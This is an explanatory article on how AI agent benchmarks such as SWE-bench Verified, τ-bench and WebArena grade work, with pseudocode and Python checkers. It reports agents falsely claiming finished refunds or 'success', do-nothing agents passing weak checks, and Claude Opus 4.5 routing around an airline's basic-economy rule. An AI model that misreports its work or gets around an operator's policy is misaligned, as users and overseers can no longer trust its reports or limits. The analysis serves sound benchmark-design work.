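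*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool called PROBE, which makes small mechanical edits to the reference patch, such as swapping `and` with `or`, and uses a language model to make subtler changes. For 385 of the 500 tasks in Verified (77%), at least one altered patch passed all the original tests. Some of these patches may be harmless rewrites that the filters missed, so 77% is not an exact measure of how many test suites are weak. PROBE produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks.

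Li and colleagues also reran UTBoost with a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Since they and Yu, Cao and colleagues graded some of the same leaderboard entries, the effects of the methods can be compared directly:

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost, rerun by Li and colleagues | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
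| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

Across ten agents, PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost 129, but only 14 patches were in both groups. Each method evidently misses many errors the other finds. The larger drops with SWE-ABS could mean that it finds more wrong patches, or that it rejects more correct ones.

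### Keeping the new tests fair

To guard against overfitting, Li and colleagues restrict their tests to the program's public functions. PROBE then rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or changing the type of loop, and discards any test that fails on a rewritten version. A language model also screens out tests that seem tied to the reference. These checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. Two of the researchers read 66 of the rejected patches and judged essentially all of the rejections justified, with one ambiguous case.

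Each rewritten patch still behaves exactly like the reference, so rewriting can't expose a test that unfairly rejects other correct behavior. In the small example, renaming `token` would not expose the unfair test about spaces. Only a correct patch that behaves differently, such as the one with `strip`, would expose it.

The equivalent patches in SWE-ABS have the same limitation. Yu, Cao and colleagues give an example that differs from the reference only by a missing comment. Loosened tests can also still be too strict. In another Astropy task, GPT-5 replaced a check for an exact error message with a check for several words in it, including "expected" and "found". A clear message that used other words would still fail.

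Yu, Cao and colleagues therefore read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found overfitted tests in 53. One of these tasks was to fix a crash that occurred when pytest, a testing tool, displayed a certain kind of data. The reference patch happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required this limit, although the issue didn't mention it. The researchers corrected or removed such tests by hand before calculating the final scores.

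*SWE-ABS* describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* distinguishes it from the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which nobody measured. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so almost a quarter of the rejections depend on tests for tasks that needed manual repair.

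Some of the remaining tests are debatable too. One Django task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The reference patch first converts the password to text. A SWE-ABS test uses a number as the password and rejects 25 patches that leave out the conversion. These patches do fail on a number, but the issue as *SWE-ABS* summarises it doesn't say that passwords can be numbers. Wang and colleagues might have put these patches among their undecided cases.

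Counting rejections alone would reward overfitted tests. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often tests written by coding agents accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches (88.6%) but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones.

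Lu and colleagues took their labels from the benchmarks' official tests, after removing tasks whose tests looked faulty, so any remaining errors in those tests carry over into the results. A good strengthening study should still report these two rates. To get its labels, it would need people to write or check correct patches that behave differently from the reference wherever the issue allows it.

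### What maintainers reject

Even perfect tests check only what code does, but maintainers also care about how it is written. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 of the original human patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest.

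The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, though they might have guessed or remembered a human one. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

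Across the five models, the test pass rate averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Some of this gap arose because the reviewers were strict with human patches too, accepting only 68% of them even though the projects had merged them all years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), and roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests would still not have been accepted.

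The adjustment uses the earlier formula p = (q − f)/(s − f) with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It treats the merged human patches as correct and assumes maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, the 34% would become 46% instead of 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

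Reviewers often disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed for only 118 patches. In METR's study, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the project and how much from that person's standards.

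The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue properly or contains a bug.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch breaks other code in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, badly styled or out of line with the project's standards.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more test-passing patches that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic models'.

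METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and not significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

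### Why one in 27 and 59.4% can both be right

In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and only one of the issues (3.7%) had a valid patch. In its February audit, by contrast, OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

The samples differ. OpenAI picked tasks that one of its models kept failing, so its sample was more likely to include unfair tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR did not choose them at random. They cover only three projects, which don't include Django, SymPy or pylint, the sources of several of OpenAI's examples.

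The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests or description could make a good solution fail, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular failed patch was good. If a task has an unfair test but the reviewed patch was wrong for another reason, the task counts as faulty for OpenAI but not for METR.

METR's number is also very imprecise. Even if the 27 issues were a random sample, finding one case among them would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit showed that at least 16.4% of all tasks in Verified were faulty, which is within that range.

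### Wrong predicate or narrow measure

METR's three reasons for rejection call for different responses. If a patch doesn't resolve the issue or breaks other code, the predicate has passed a patch it was meant to reject, and its author should look for the missing test. For example, Wang and colleagues' SymPy patch fixed the reported crash but removed a check that users relied on.

Code that works but is badly written should still pass a test of its behaviour, and making that test stricter would only add false fails. The benchmark's author can report the score as the share of issues resolved, without claiming to know how many patches a project would merge. To measure merge-ready work, the author needs another grader for code quality, such as a rubric, and has to decide before combining the results whether poor style alone should fail a run.

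## τ-bench: checking the final state of a database

A customer-service agent's work is easier to check than code because it ends up as records in a database, and a program can compare each record with the expected one. The customer-service company Sierra released τ-bench, which grades agents this way, in June 2024. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds technical support for a telecom company.

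### Grading a refund

In each task, the agent gets a written company policy and a set of tools that read or change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, the predicate compares the database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The software creates the expected database by running a list of reference actions on a fresh copy of the initial database.

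Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp, get the money back on the card they paid with, and know how much they will receive. The lamp arrived last week, and the policy allows returns within 30 days. The task and its predicate could look like this:

```
task.reference_actions = [return_item(order=1042, item="lamp", refund_to="card_1")]
task.required_texts    = ["$84"]

function passes(run, task):
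    expected = fresh copy of the starting database
    apply task.reference_actions to expected
    if run.final_database != expected:
        return FAIL
    for each text in task.required_texts:
        if no message from the agent contains text:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

| What the agent does | Database | "$84" in a message | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the card and gives the amount | matches | yes | pass |
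| Announces an $84 refund but calls no tool | differs | yes | fail |
| Refunds $84 to a gift card instead | differs | yes | fail |
| Refunds the card, gives the amount and cancels another order | differs | yes | fail |
| Refunds the card but never gives the amount | matches | no | fail |

The agent can look up any number of orders, because reading a record doesn't change it. As the cancelled order shows, the main advantage of comparing the whole database is that the predicate catches harmful side effects its author never thought of.

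This only works if the environment behaves the same way every time. If the software stamps each refund with the real time or a random number, two correct runs produce different databases, and at least one of them fails the check. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, therefore fixes the clock and derives each record's identifier from its contents.

### What agents say they did

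Agents often announce a refund that they never made. Advani (2026) collected 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight families of models in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action. The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer also has tools and can check whether the problem is gone. The customer's ability to check might discourage false claims, though one such domain is too few to tell.

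A predicate that relied on the agent's closing message would accept all these runs. Its false-pass rate f would be the share of failures in which the agent claims success. In Advani's data, this share ranges from 13% to 79% depending on the model. If two agents both truly succeeded 70% of the time and always reported their successes, the one with f = 0.13 would score about 74% and the one with f = 0.79 would score about 94%.

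Giving the whole transcript to a judge model didn't help much. Advani tried five judges with several prompts and measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more doubtful than a random real success. Guessing gives 50%, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 65%, even with the task's specification in the prompt. The judges gave higher completion ratings to runs with confident closing language, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

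The 45% for the airline is probably too high, because Advani treats the benchmark's verdicts as correct. If an agent changed a booking properly and truthfully said so, but failed because the expected database was wrong, the run counts as a false claim. But false claims were also common in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps in which agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which agents recorded a result, they recorded "success" in 75.8%. These figures exclude agents that stopped without reporting anything and agent designs that always report success.

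The final database state doesn't always show whether the agent followed procedure either. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench passed, the agent broke some procedure, for example by skipping a check that the policy required.

### The agent that does nothing

Now suppose the lamp arrived 60 days ago. The agent should refuse the refund, so the list of reference actions is empty and the expected final database is the same as the starting one. If the task also lists no required text, an agent can pass without reading the policy or answering the customer.

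Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks deliberately asked for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Whether these are false passes depends on what the task is. Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity, the absence of false passes and false fails, from task validity, which requires that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being measured. If the task is to leave the ticket unchanged, the silent agent did it and the pass is correct, but the task is a poor measure of customer service. If the task is to give the customer a correct refusal, the pass is false. The paper lists the problem under both headings, which seems fair because changing either the task or the predicate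 could fix it.

They turned the two ideas, along with advice on reporting results, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks:

- **Software:** SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench
- **Security:** Cybench
- **General questions:** GAIA
- **Websites, computers and customer service:** WebArena, OSWorld and τ-bench

Seven of the ten benchmarks violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. In several, an agent could pass without doing the task.

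Some predicates checked too little. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and each program's output on arrays of random numbers is compared with a reference program's output. The numbers varied but the arrays' shapes and memory layouts didn't, so programs that would fail on other shapes or layouts passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

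CVE-Bench, which they helped revise with the checklist, tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For an attack that works by delaying the database's replies, the predicate looked for a delay command in the database log. But a command can appear in the log without having run, so the predicate overstated performance by 32.5 points. Correcting another faulty check lowered success rates by 10%.

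OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, had the opposite problem. Some of its predicates checked for particular elements on live web pages. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke, and a leading agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 points too low.

### Running the check and making inaction fail

A do-nothing run costs almost nothing, so an author can repeat the check whenever a task or predicate changes:

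1. Start each task, end the run immediately and grade it.
2. List every task that passes. For each one, add a check or record why inaction should be enough.
3. Publish the do-nothing score beside the agents' scores, so that readers can see the floor.

Another useful test is to grade a run in which the agent does nothing except announce that it has finished, to expose predicates that rely on the closing message.

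Zhang and colleagues ran the do-nothing check on the 146 airline and banking tasks whose near-misses they also tested. In 24 of these, all airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing, so the do-nothing run matched the expected database. For 23 of those 24, the predicate also required no text, so the run received full marks. The do-nothing run failed all 72 tasks they tested from two benchmarks of command-line and scientific work. The weakness therefore mainly affects tasks in which the right outcome is no change.

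The most direct fix is to require some output. In the late-return task, the agent could be required to tell the customer when the lamp was delivered, which it can learn only by looking up the order. Giving the date still doesn't show that the agent refused for the right reason, and searching for words like "cannot" would miss many polite refusals. The task author could instead give the agent a tool that records a refusal and its reason. A correct refusal would then change the database, so an agent that did nothing would fail.

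Another fix is to write tasks in pairs that differ in only one fact, such as whether the lamp arrived 7 or 60 days ago. An agent that does nothing passes only the 60-day task, and an agent that refunds everyone passes only the 7-day task. Each scores 50% if the tasks count separately and zero if the agent has to pass both. An agent that decides each refund by coin toss passes both a quarter of the time.

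*AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judge models on long computer tasks, uses pairs of this kind. For each pair, professional annotators wrote and completed two slightly different tasks. Doing one when asked for the other counts as a failure, so a correct run of one is also a realistic wrong run of the other.

Anthropic recommends the same balance across a whole set of tasks. When its developers tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times, they included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If they had tested only the first kind, they could have built a model that searched for almost everything.

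### Listing expected and forbidden changes

Comparing the whole database can be too strict. A real agent might add a note to the customer's account or save a draft email, and either would make the database differ from the expected one. Srivastava instead compares the databases before and after the run and checks the changes against two lists. Applied to the lamp, the predicate would look like this:

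```
changes = differences between the starting and final databases

FAIL if an expected change is missing         # $84 back on card_1
FAIL if a forbidden change is present         # another refund, a cancelled order
FAIL if the agent moved money that needed a person's approval
FAIL if a required text pattern is missing    # "$84"
PASS otherwise
```

A judge model rates only the quality of written replies, and its rating never affects the verdict. This separation is sensible because an agent that writes a good message but fails to issue a required refund has still failed the task.

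The line about approval reflects how finance departments work. In 278 of the benchmark's 1,014 task descriptions, the agent has to prepare a payment, payroll, signature or filing and leave it for a person to approve. The agent fails if it initiates a payment itself, even when the amount and recipient are correct. An agent that does nothing would never make an unauthorised payment, so the list of expected changes has to include the prepared payment.

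Only 40 of the tasks had runnable predicates in the main suite when Srivastava published the benchmark. The reference solutions pass all 40.

The list of forbidden changes is the weak point because it covers only the damage somebody anticipated. Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AGENTMERCURY*, reduce this problem by writing some rules once for a whole simulated business. One rule might be that a certain event in one system requires a matching record in another. The software doesn't enforce the rule during the run, so an agent can break it, and the predicate can check it at the end along with the task's own conditions. An author could also list the harmless changes and fail any run that makes other unexpected changes. This would still catch damage nobody anticipated, as τ-bench does, but allow the note and the draft email.

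### The basic economy loophole

The airline policy in τ²-bench prohibits changes to basic economy bookings. When a simulated customer asked for such a change, the task's expected response was a refusal, so the expected database left the booking unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways to help. It either cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the customer to a higher cabin class and then changed the flights. The policy allowed the upgrade, and it allowed flight changes in every class except basic economy. These runs failed because the final database didn't match the expected one.

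Anthropic's evaluation guide says that the model "actually came up with a better solution for the user". The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy, which was meant to prevent this outcome.

There is a good case for the agent, which had only the written policy to go by and stayed within it at every step. A customer who is entitled to cancel can buy another ticket anyway, and one who upgrades pays the difference in fare. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the original τ-bench and also treated cancelling and rebooking as compliant in one airline task and upgrading before a change as compliant in another.

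On the other hand, the agent was working for the airline, and the restriction has little effect if customer-service staff can get around it in two steps. The system card also mentions lowering the cabin class again after the change, which could mean the airline loses the higher fare too.

I think the task, including its predicate, is mostly to blame, because the policy was ambiguous and the predicate enforced one reading of it. SWE-bench's hidden tests have the same flaw when they require a function name that the issue never mentions. An experiment by Anthropic supports this view: the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly ruled out any path to a modification. An author who wants to test refusal should write the policy that way. If the existing wording stays, the predicate should accept both a refusal and a change made through permitted steps.

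A careful reader of the policy could have found the loophole before any agent ran. Apparently nobody did, or at least nobody adjusted the expected database, and the problem was exposed only when a capable model ran the task.

### Corrected versions

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and shop task and released the result as τ-bench Verified. They estimate that errors had limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. In one shop task, the reference solution exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy required a different option. In an airline task, the reference solution gave a delayed passenger a $150 certificate without first making the change or cancellation that the policy required.

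In three airline tasks, the reference solution was an empty list of actions, but according to the audit the agent should have cancelled a booking, moved a trip or bought a new ticket. The predicate therefore failed agents that did the right thing and passed agents that did nothing.

Cuadron and colleagues also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For instance, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two, and the predicate accepts only one of them. The researchers added details to the instructions and accepted more than one outcome where several are valid, such as a new booking with either no bags or three free ones. In the pseudocode above, the comparison would then check whether the final database matches any state in a list.

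The corrections changed the order of the models as well as their scores:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Corrections by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | Anthropic |
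| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

The two groups used different corrections and set-ups, so their scores aren't comparable across groups. Within the first group, GPT-5 moves from last place to first after the corrections. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are level at about 70% on the original tasks but more than 10 points apart on the corrected ones. Cuadron and colleagues estimated the limit on the original tasks at about 70%, so the faulty tasks may have hidden a real difference.

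Anthropic wrote its corrections partly in response to what Claude Opus 4.5 had done, and that model gained the most from them. This may be because it is the best of the three models, or because the corrections favoured the model whose failures Anthropic had read. Anthropic did submit the corrections to the benchmark's maintainers, so others could inspect them, and it advised against using the airline tasks to compare models.

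Dropping the faulty tasks avoids having to write new answers. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A companion page, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, scores agents on the other 26, and the highest accuracy rises from 58.8% to 83.1%. With only 26 tasks, though, each one accounts for almost four percentage points.

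Sierra corrected airline, shop and telecom tasks in its next version, τ³-bench, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates to March 2026. Future AGI, a software vendor, counts more than 75 corrected tasks. Sierra's release announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits Amazon's audit and several contributions from Anthropic. The changes fix wrong expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten the grading criteria.

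Later benchmarks in the same style still need this kind of review. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions automatically, reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, and corrected 101 of them. Replaying a solution shows that the software can execute it, but a person may still have to check whether it breaks the policy.

Some tasks still seem to reward doing nothing after the corrections. Zhang and colleagues found 23 airline tasks that give full marks to an agent that does nothing. They probably used the corrected versions, because they also tested the banking tasks, which Sierra introduced with τ³-bench. Correcting a reference solution can also create such a task. Once the undeserved $150 certificate is removed, the right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes unless the task author also requires an explanation to the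 customer.

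## Data extraction: matching output to a schema and to expected values

In τ-bench, the software writes the database records, so every agent's refund is recorded in the same format. An agent that extracts data from a document writes the record itself, and may write a date as 2026-03-04 or 4 March 2026. A character-by-character comparison would treat these as different values, even though they are the same date. The predicate has to ignore such differences and still catch real mistakes.

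### A predicate for one invoice

Suppose a British company asks an agent to turn a supplier's invoice into JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. The invoice contains:

- the supplier, Northgate Supplies Ltd, and the invoice number, INV-0417
- the invoice date, 04/03/2026, and the date when payment is due, 03/04/2026
- 10 office chairs for £1,250.00 and 3 desk lamps for £100.00
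- the total, £1,350.00
- an empty box for a purchase order number

The agent also has to work out unit prices, which the invoice doesn't show. A correct output looks like this:

```json
{"supplier": "Northgate Supplies Ltd", "invoice_number": "INV-0417",
 "invoice_date": "2026-03-04", "total": "1350.00", "po_number": null,
 "lines": [
   {"description": "Office chair", "quantity": 10, "unit_price": "125.00"},
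   {"description": "Desk lamp", "quantity": 3, "unit_price": "33.33"}]}
```

The agent receives a schema that lists the fields and their types. The Python version below requires every field and forbids extra ones. The purchase order number may be null (JSON's marker for "no value"), but no text field may be an empty string.

```python
import json, re
from datetime import date, datetime
from decimal import Decimal
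from jsonschema import Draft202012Validator

def record(**fields):
    return {"type": "object", "properties": fields,
            "required": list(fields), "additionalProperties": False}

TEXT = {"type": "string", "minLength": 1}
LINE = record(description=TEXT, quantity={"type": "integer"}, unit_price=TEXT)
SCHEMA = record(
    supplier=TEXT, invoice_number=TEXT, invoice_date=TEXT, total=TEXT,
    po_number={"type": ["string", "null"], "minLength": 1},
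    lines={"type": "array", "items": LINE})

EXPECTED = {
    "supplier": {"northgate supplies ltd", "northgate supplies limited"},
    "invoice_number": "INV-0417",
    "invoice_date": date(2026, 3, 4),
    "total": Decimal("1350.00"),
    "po_number": None,
    "lines": [("office chair", 10, Decimal("125.00")),
              ("desk lamp", 3, Decimal("33.33"))]}
```

The next three functions normalise the output, which means that they convert different spellings of a value into one form.

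```python
def clean(text):                      # collapse spaces, ignore case
    return " ".join(text.split()).casefold()

def money(text):                      # "£1,350.00" becomes 1350.00
    digits = re.sub(r"[£,\s]", "", text)
    return Decimal(digits) if re.fullmatch(r"\d+(\.\d+)?", digits) else None

def day(text):                        # British order: day before month
    for pattern in ("%Y-%m-%d", "%d/%m/%Y", "%d %B %Y"):
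        try:
            return datetime.strptime(text.strip(), pattern).date()
        except ValueError:
            continue
    return None
```

The predicate parses the output, validates it against the schema and compares each field's value under its own rule. The invoice number and printed total must match exactly, the supplier must be one of two accepted names, and a unit price may differ by less than half a penny because the agent had to divide to get it.

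```python
def same_line(got, want):
    name, quantity, price = want
    got_price = money(got["unit_price"])
    return (clean(got["description"]) == name
            and got["quantity"] == quantity
            and got_price is not None
            and abs(got_price - price) < Decimal("0.005"))

def same_lines(got, want):            # order does not matter
    unused = list(got)
    for line in want:
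        match = next((g for g in unused if same_line(g, line)), None)
        if match is None:
            return False
        unused.remove(match)
    return not unused                 # an extra line also fails

def passes(raw):
    try:
        got = json.loads(raw)
    except ValueError:
        return False
    if not Draft202012Validator(SCHEMA).is_valid(got):
        return False
    return (clean(got["supplier"]) in EXPECTED["supplier"]
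            and got["invoice_number"].strip() == EXPECTED["invoice_number"]
            and day(got["invoice_date"]) == EXPECTED["invoice_date"]
            and money(got["total"]) == EXPECTED["total"]
            and got["po_number"] == EXPECTED["po_number"]
            and same_lines(got["lines"], EXPECTED["lines"]))
```

The table shows grades for three variants of the correct output. For comparison, it includes a check of the schema alone and a check that the JSON is identical to the version above.

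| Output | Schema check only | Identical JSON | Full predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the payment date, `2026-04-03`, as the invoice date | pass | fail | fail |
| Writes `NORTHGATE SUPPLIES LTD`, `4 March 2026` and `£1,350.00` | pass | fail | pass |
| Lists the desk lamps before the office chairs | pass | fail | pass |

### Valid output and correct output

A schema check can catch a missing field or a word where a number should be, but not the wrong date in the first row, because the schema requires only that the field contain text. A stricter schema could require a particular date format, but the wrong date, 3 April, would still pass if written in that format.

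The gap between valid output and correct values can be wide on real documents. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 35 documents, including company accounts, loan agreements and sports results. For the sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The 12.5% understates the models' accuracy because the benchmark counts a whole list of athletes as one field, and differences in structure could fail the list even when most of its values were right.

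Invalid output isn't always wrong either. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 had a comma before a closing bracket, which a strict JSON parser rejects. Whether the predicate should repair this easily fixed error depends on where the output goes next. If the company's accounting software would reject the file, the agent hasn't done the job.

Model providers offer a mode that forces the output to follow a given schema, but in this test it lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, mainly because the providers' software rejected some of the more complex schemas. No model produced a valid output for the longest schema, which had 369 fields, with or without this mode. The test used models from late 2025, and newer ones handle longer schemas.

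### Null, missing and empty

If the purchase order box on an invoice is empty, an agent could report this in at least four ways: null, an empty string, the text "N/A", or no field at all. If the prompt specifies null, the schema rejects the missing field and the empty string, and the value comparison rejects "N/A". Without that instruction, the predicate should accept all four because they mean the same thing.

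Ferguson and colleagues distinguish null from missing so that they can separate omissions, where the output leaves out a value that the document contains, from hallucinations, where it supplies a value that the document doesn't contain. A clerk would probably notice a blank purchase order number, but an invented one could charge the invoice to somebody else's budget.

A second benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, is by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software. It treats a missing field as null and gives credit for a correct null, so an agent that returned an empty JSON object would get every blank field right. The silent agent in τ-bench gets credit in a similar way. Some of the tax forms in *ExtractBench* have more than 1,300 fields, many of them blank.

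### Pairing line items

An invoice's lines have no natural order, so the predicate needs a rule for pairing output lines with expected lines. Pairing them by position fails if the agent skips one. If it leaves out the first of ten lines, each of the remaining nine is compared with the wrong expected line.

The code above takes the first unused line that matches in full, which is enough for a verdict that requires every line to be right. For partial credit, the program needs to find the pairing with the fewest errors. Suppose the invoice has two lines for the same lamp at the same price, one for 3 lamps and one for 5. The agent misreads the 3 as an 8, so it returns a line with 5 and a line with 8. If the program pairs the expected 3 with the returned 5, it then has to pair the expected 5 with the returned 8, and it counts two errors. If it pairs the 5 with the 5 and the 3 with the 8, it counts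 only one.

Zhang and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, to find the pairing with the fewest mismatched values over the whole list. This is fair to an agent that misreads a value, but it can overrate one that makes things up, because an invented line that happens to contain the right quantity gets credit for it. Matching lines by an identifier such as a product code would prevent this, but an agent that misreads the code would then lose credit for the whole line.

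Sometimes the order is part of the answer, as in a list of the five best-selling products. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, lets each task specify whether its list is ordered.

### Perfect records and field scores

The invoice predicate fails the whole record if any value is wrong. With 20 fields, each right 98% of the time and independent of the others, the share of perfect records is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For 95% of records to be perfect, each field would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

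Errors are rarely independent, because a bad scan spoils many fields at once. If all the errors fell on the same 2% of invoices, 98% of the records would be perfect, compared with only 60% if no two errors fell on the same invoice. So a company can't tell from field accuracy alone how many invoices it could process without checking them.

The alternative is to score the fields. Precision is the share of returned values that are right, and recall is the share of expected values that the agent returned correctly. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R). Take an invoice with ten lines:

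| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | All fields must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven correct lines, three left out | 100% | 70% | 82% | fail |
| Ten correct lines and three invented ones | 77% | 100% | 87% | fail |

A company that relied on either list would have the wrong record of what it bought, even though both F1 scores sound respectable. If nobody will check the output, the all-fields rule is right, perhaps restricted to the fields that matter for payment. Field scores are more useful to a developer because they show what to fix.

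The LlamaIndex benchmark reports field scores for 370 documents. It calculates an F1 for each document and averages them, so a long document counts no more than a short one. Four of the 14 systems scored as follows:

| System | All documents | Receipts and invoices | More than 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 98.2% | 78.9% |
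| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 97.1% | 27.9% |

The system in the first row, made by LlamaIndex, leads overall but not on receipts and invoices, of which there are only 17. Claude Code's overall score is low partly because it returned nothing for 34 documents, mostly those with very large schemas, and each scored zero. Gemini's precision of 83.7% and recall of 26.5% show its problem with long documents. Most of what it returned was right, but it stopped long before the end of the list.

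### WebArena's string matching and its repair

Many agents report what they found in a sentence, and then there is no schema to check. *WebArena* (2023) tests agents on copies of a shop, a forum, a map service and other websites. Its predicates compare text in three ways, which *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses them, describes briefly:

- `exact_match` requires the answer to be identical to the expected text.
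- `must_include` requires the expected text to appear somewhere in the answer.
- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model whether the two mean the same.

The second rule checks only that the required text appears in the answer, so an agent can pass by listing every possibility. Zhu and colleagues showed this on τ-bench, which checks for required text in the same way. An agent that output the whole database scored 40% on the airline tasks, two percentage points more than an agent that said nothing.

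WebArena's judge model also made mistakes. In one task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which totals 53. The judge also accepted an empty reply on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's scores were between 1.4% and 5.2% too high. In their introduction, they give only the larger number and attribute it to string matching, but in their detailed findings they attribute the error to the judge as well.

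The same predicates also reject correct work. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on a subset of 165 tasks and had people review the failures. In each set-up, the reviewers found between 9 and 14 successes that WebArena had marked as failures, or 5.5 to 8.5% of the tasks. Strict formatting was a common cause. In the worst case, the predicates accepted 43 runs and wrongly rejected 14, so they rejected at least about a quarter of the real successes.

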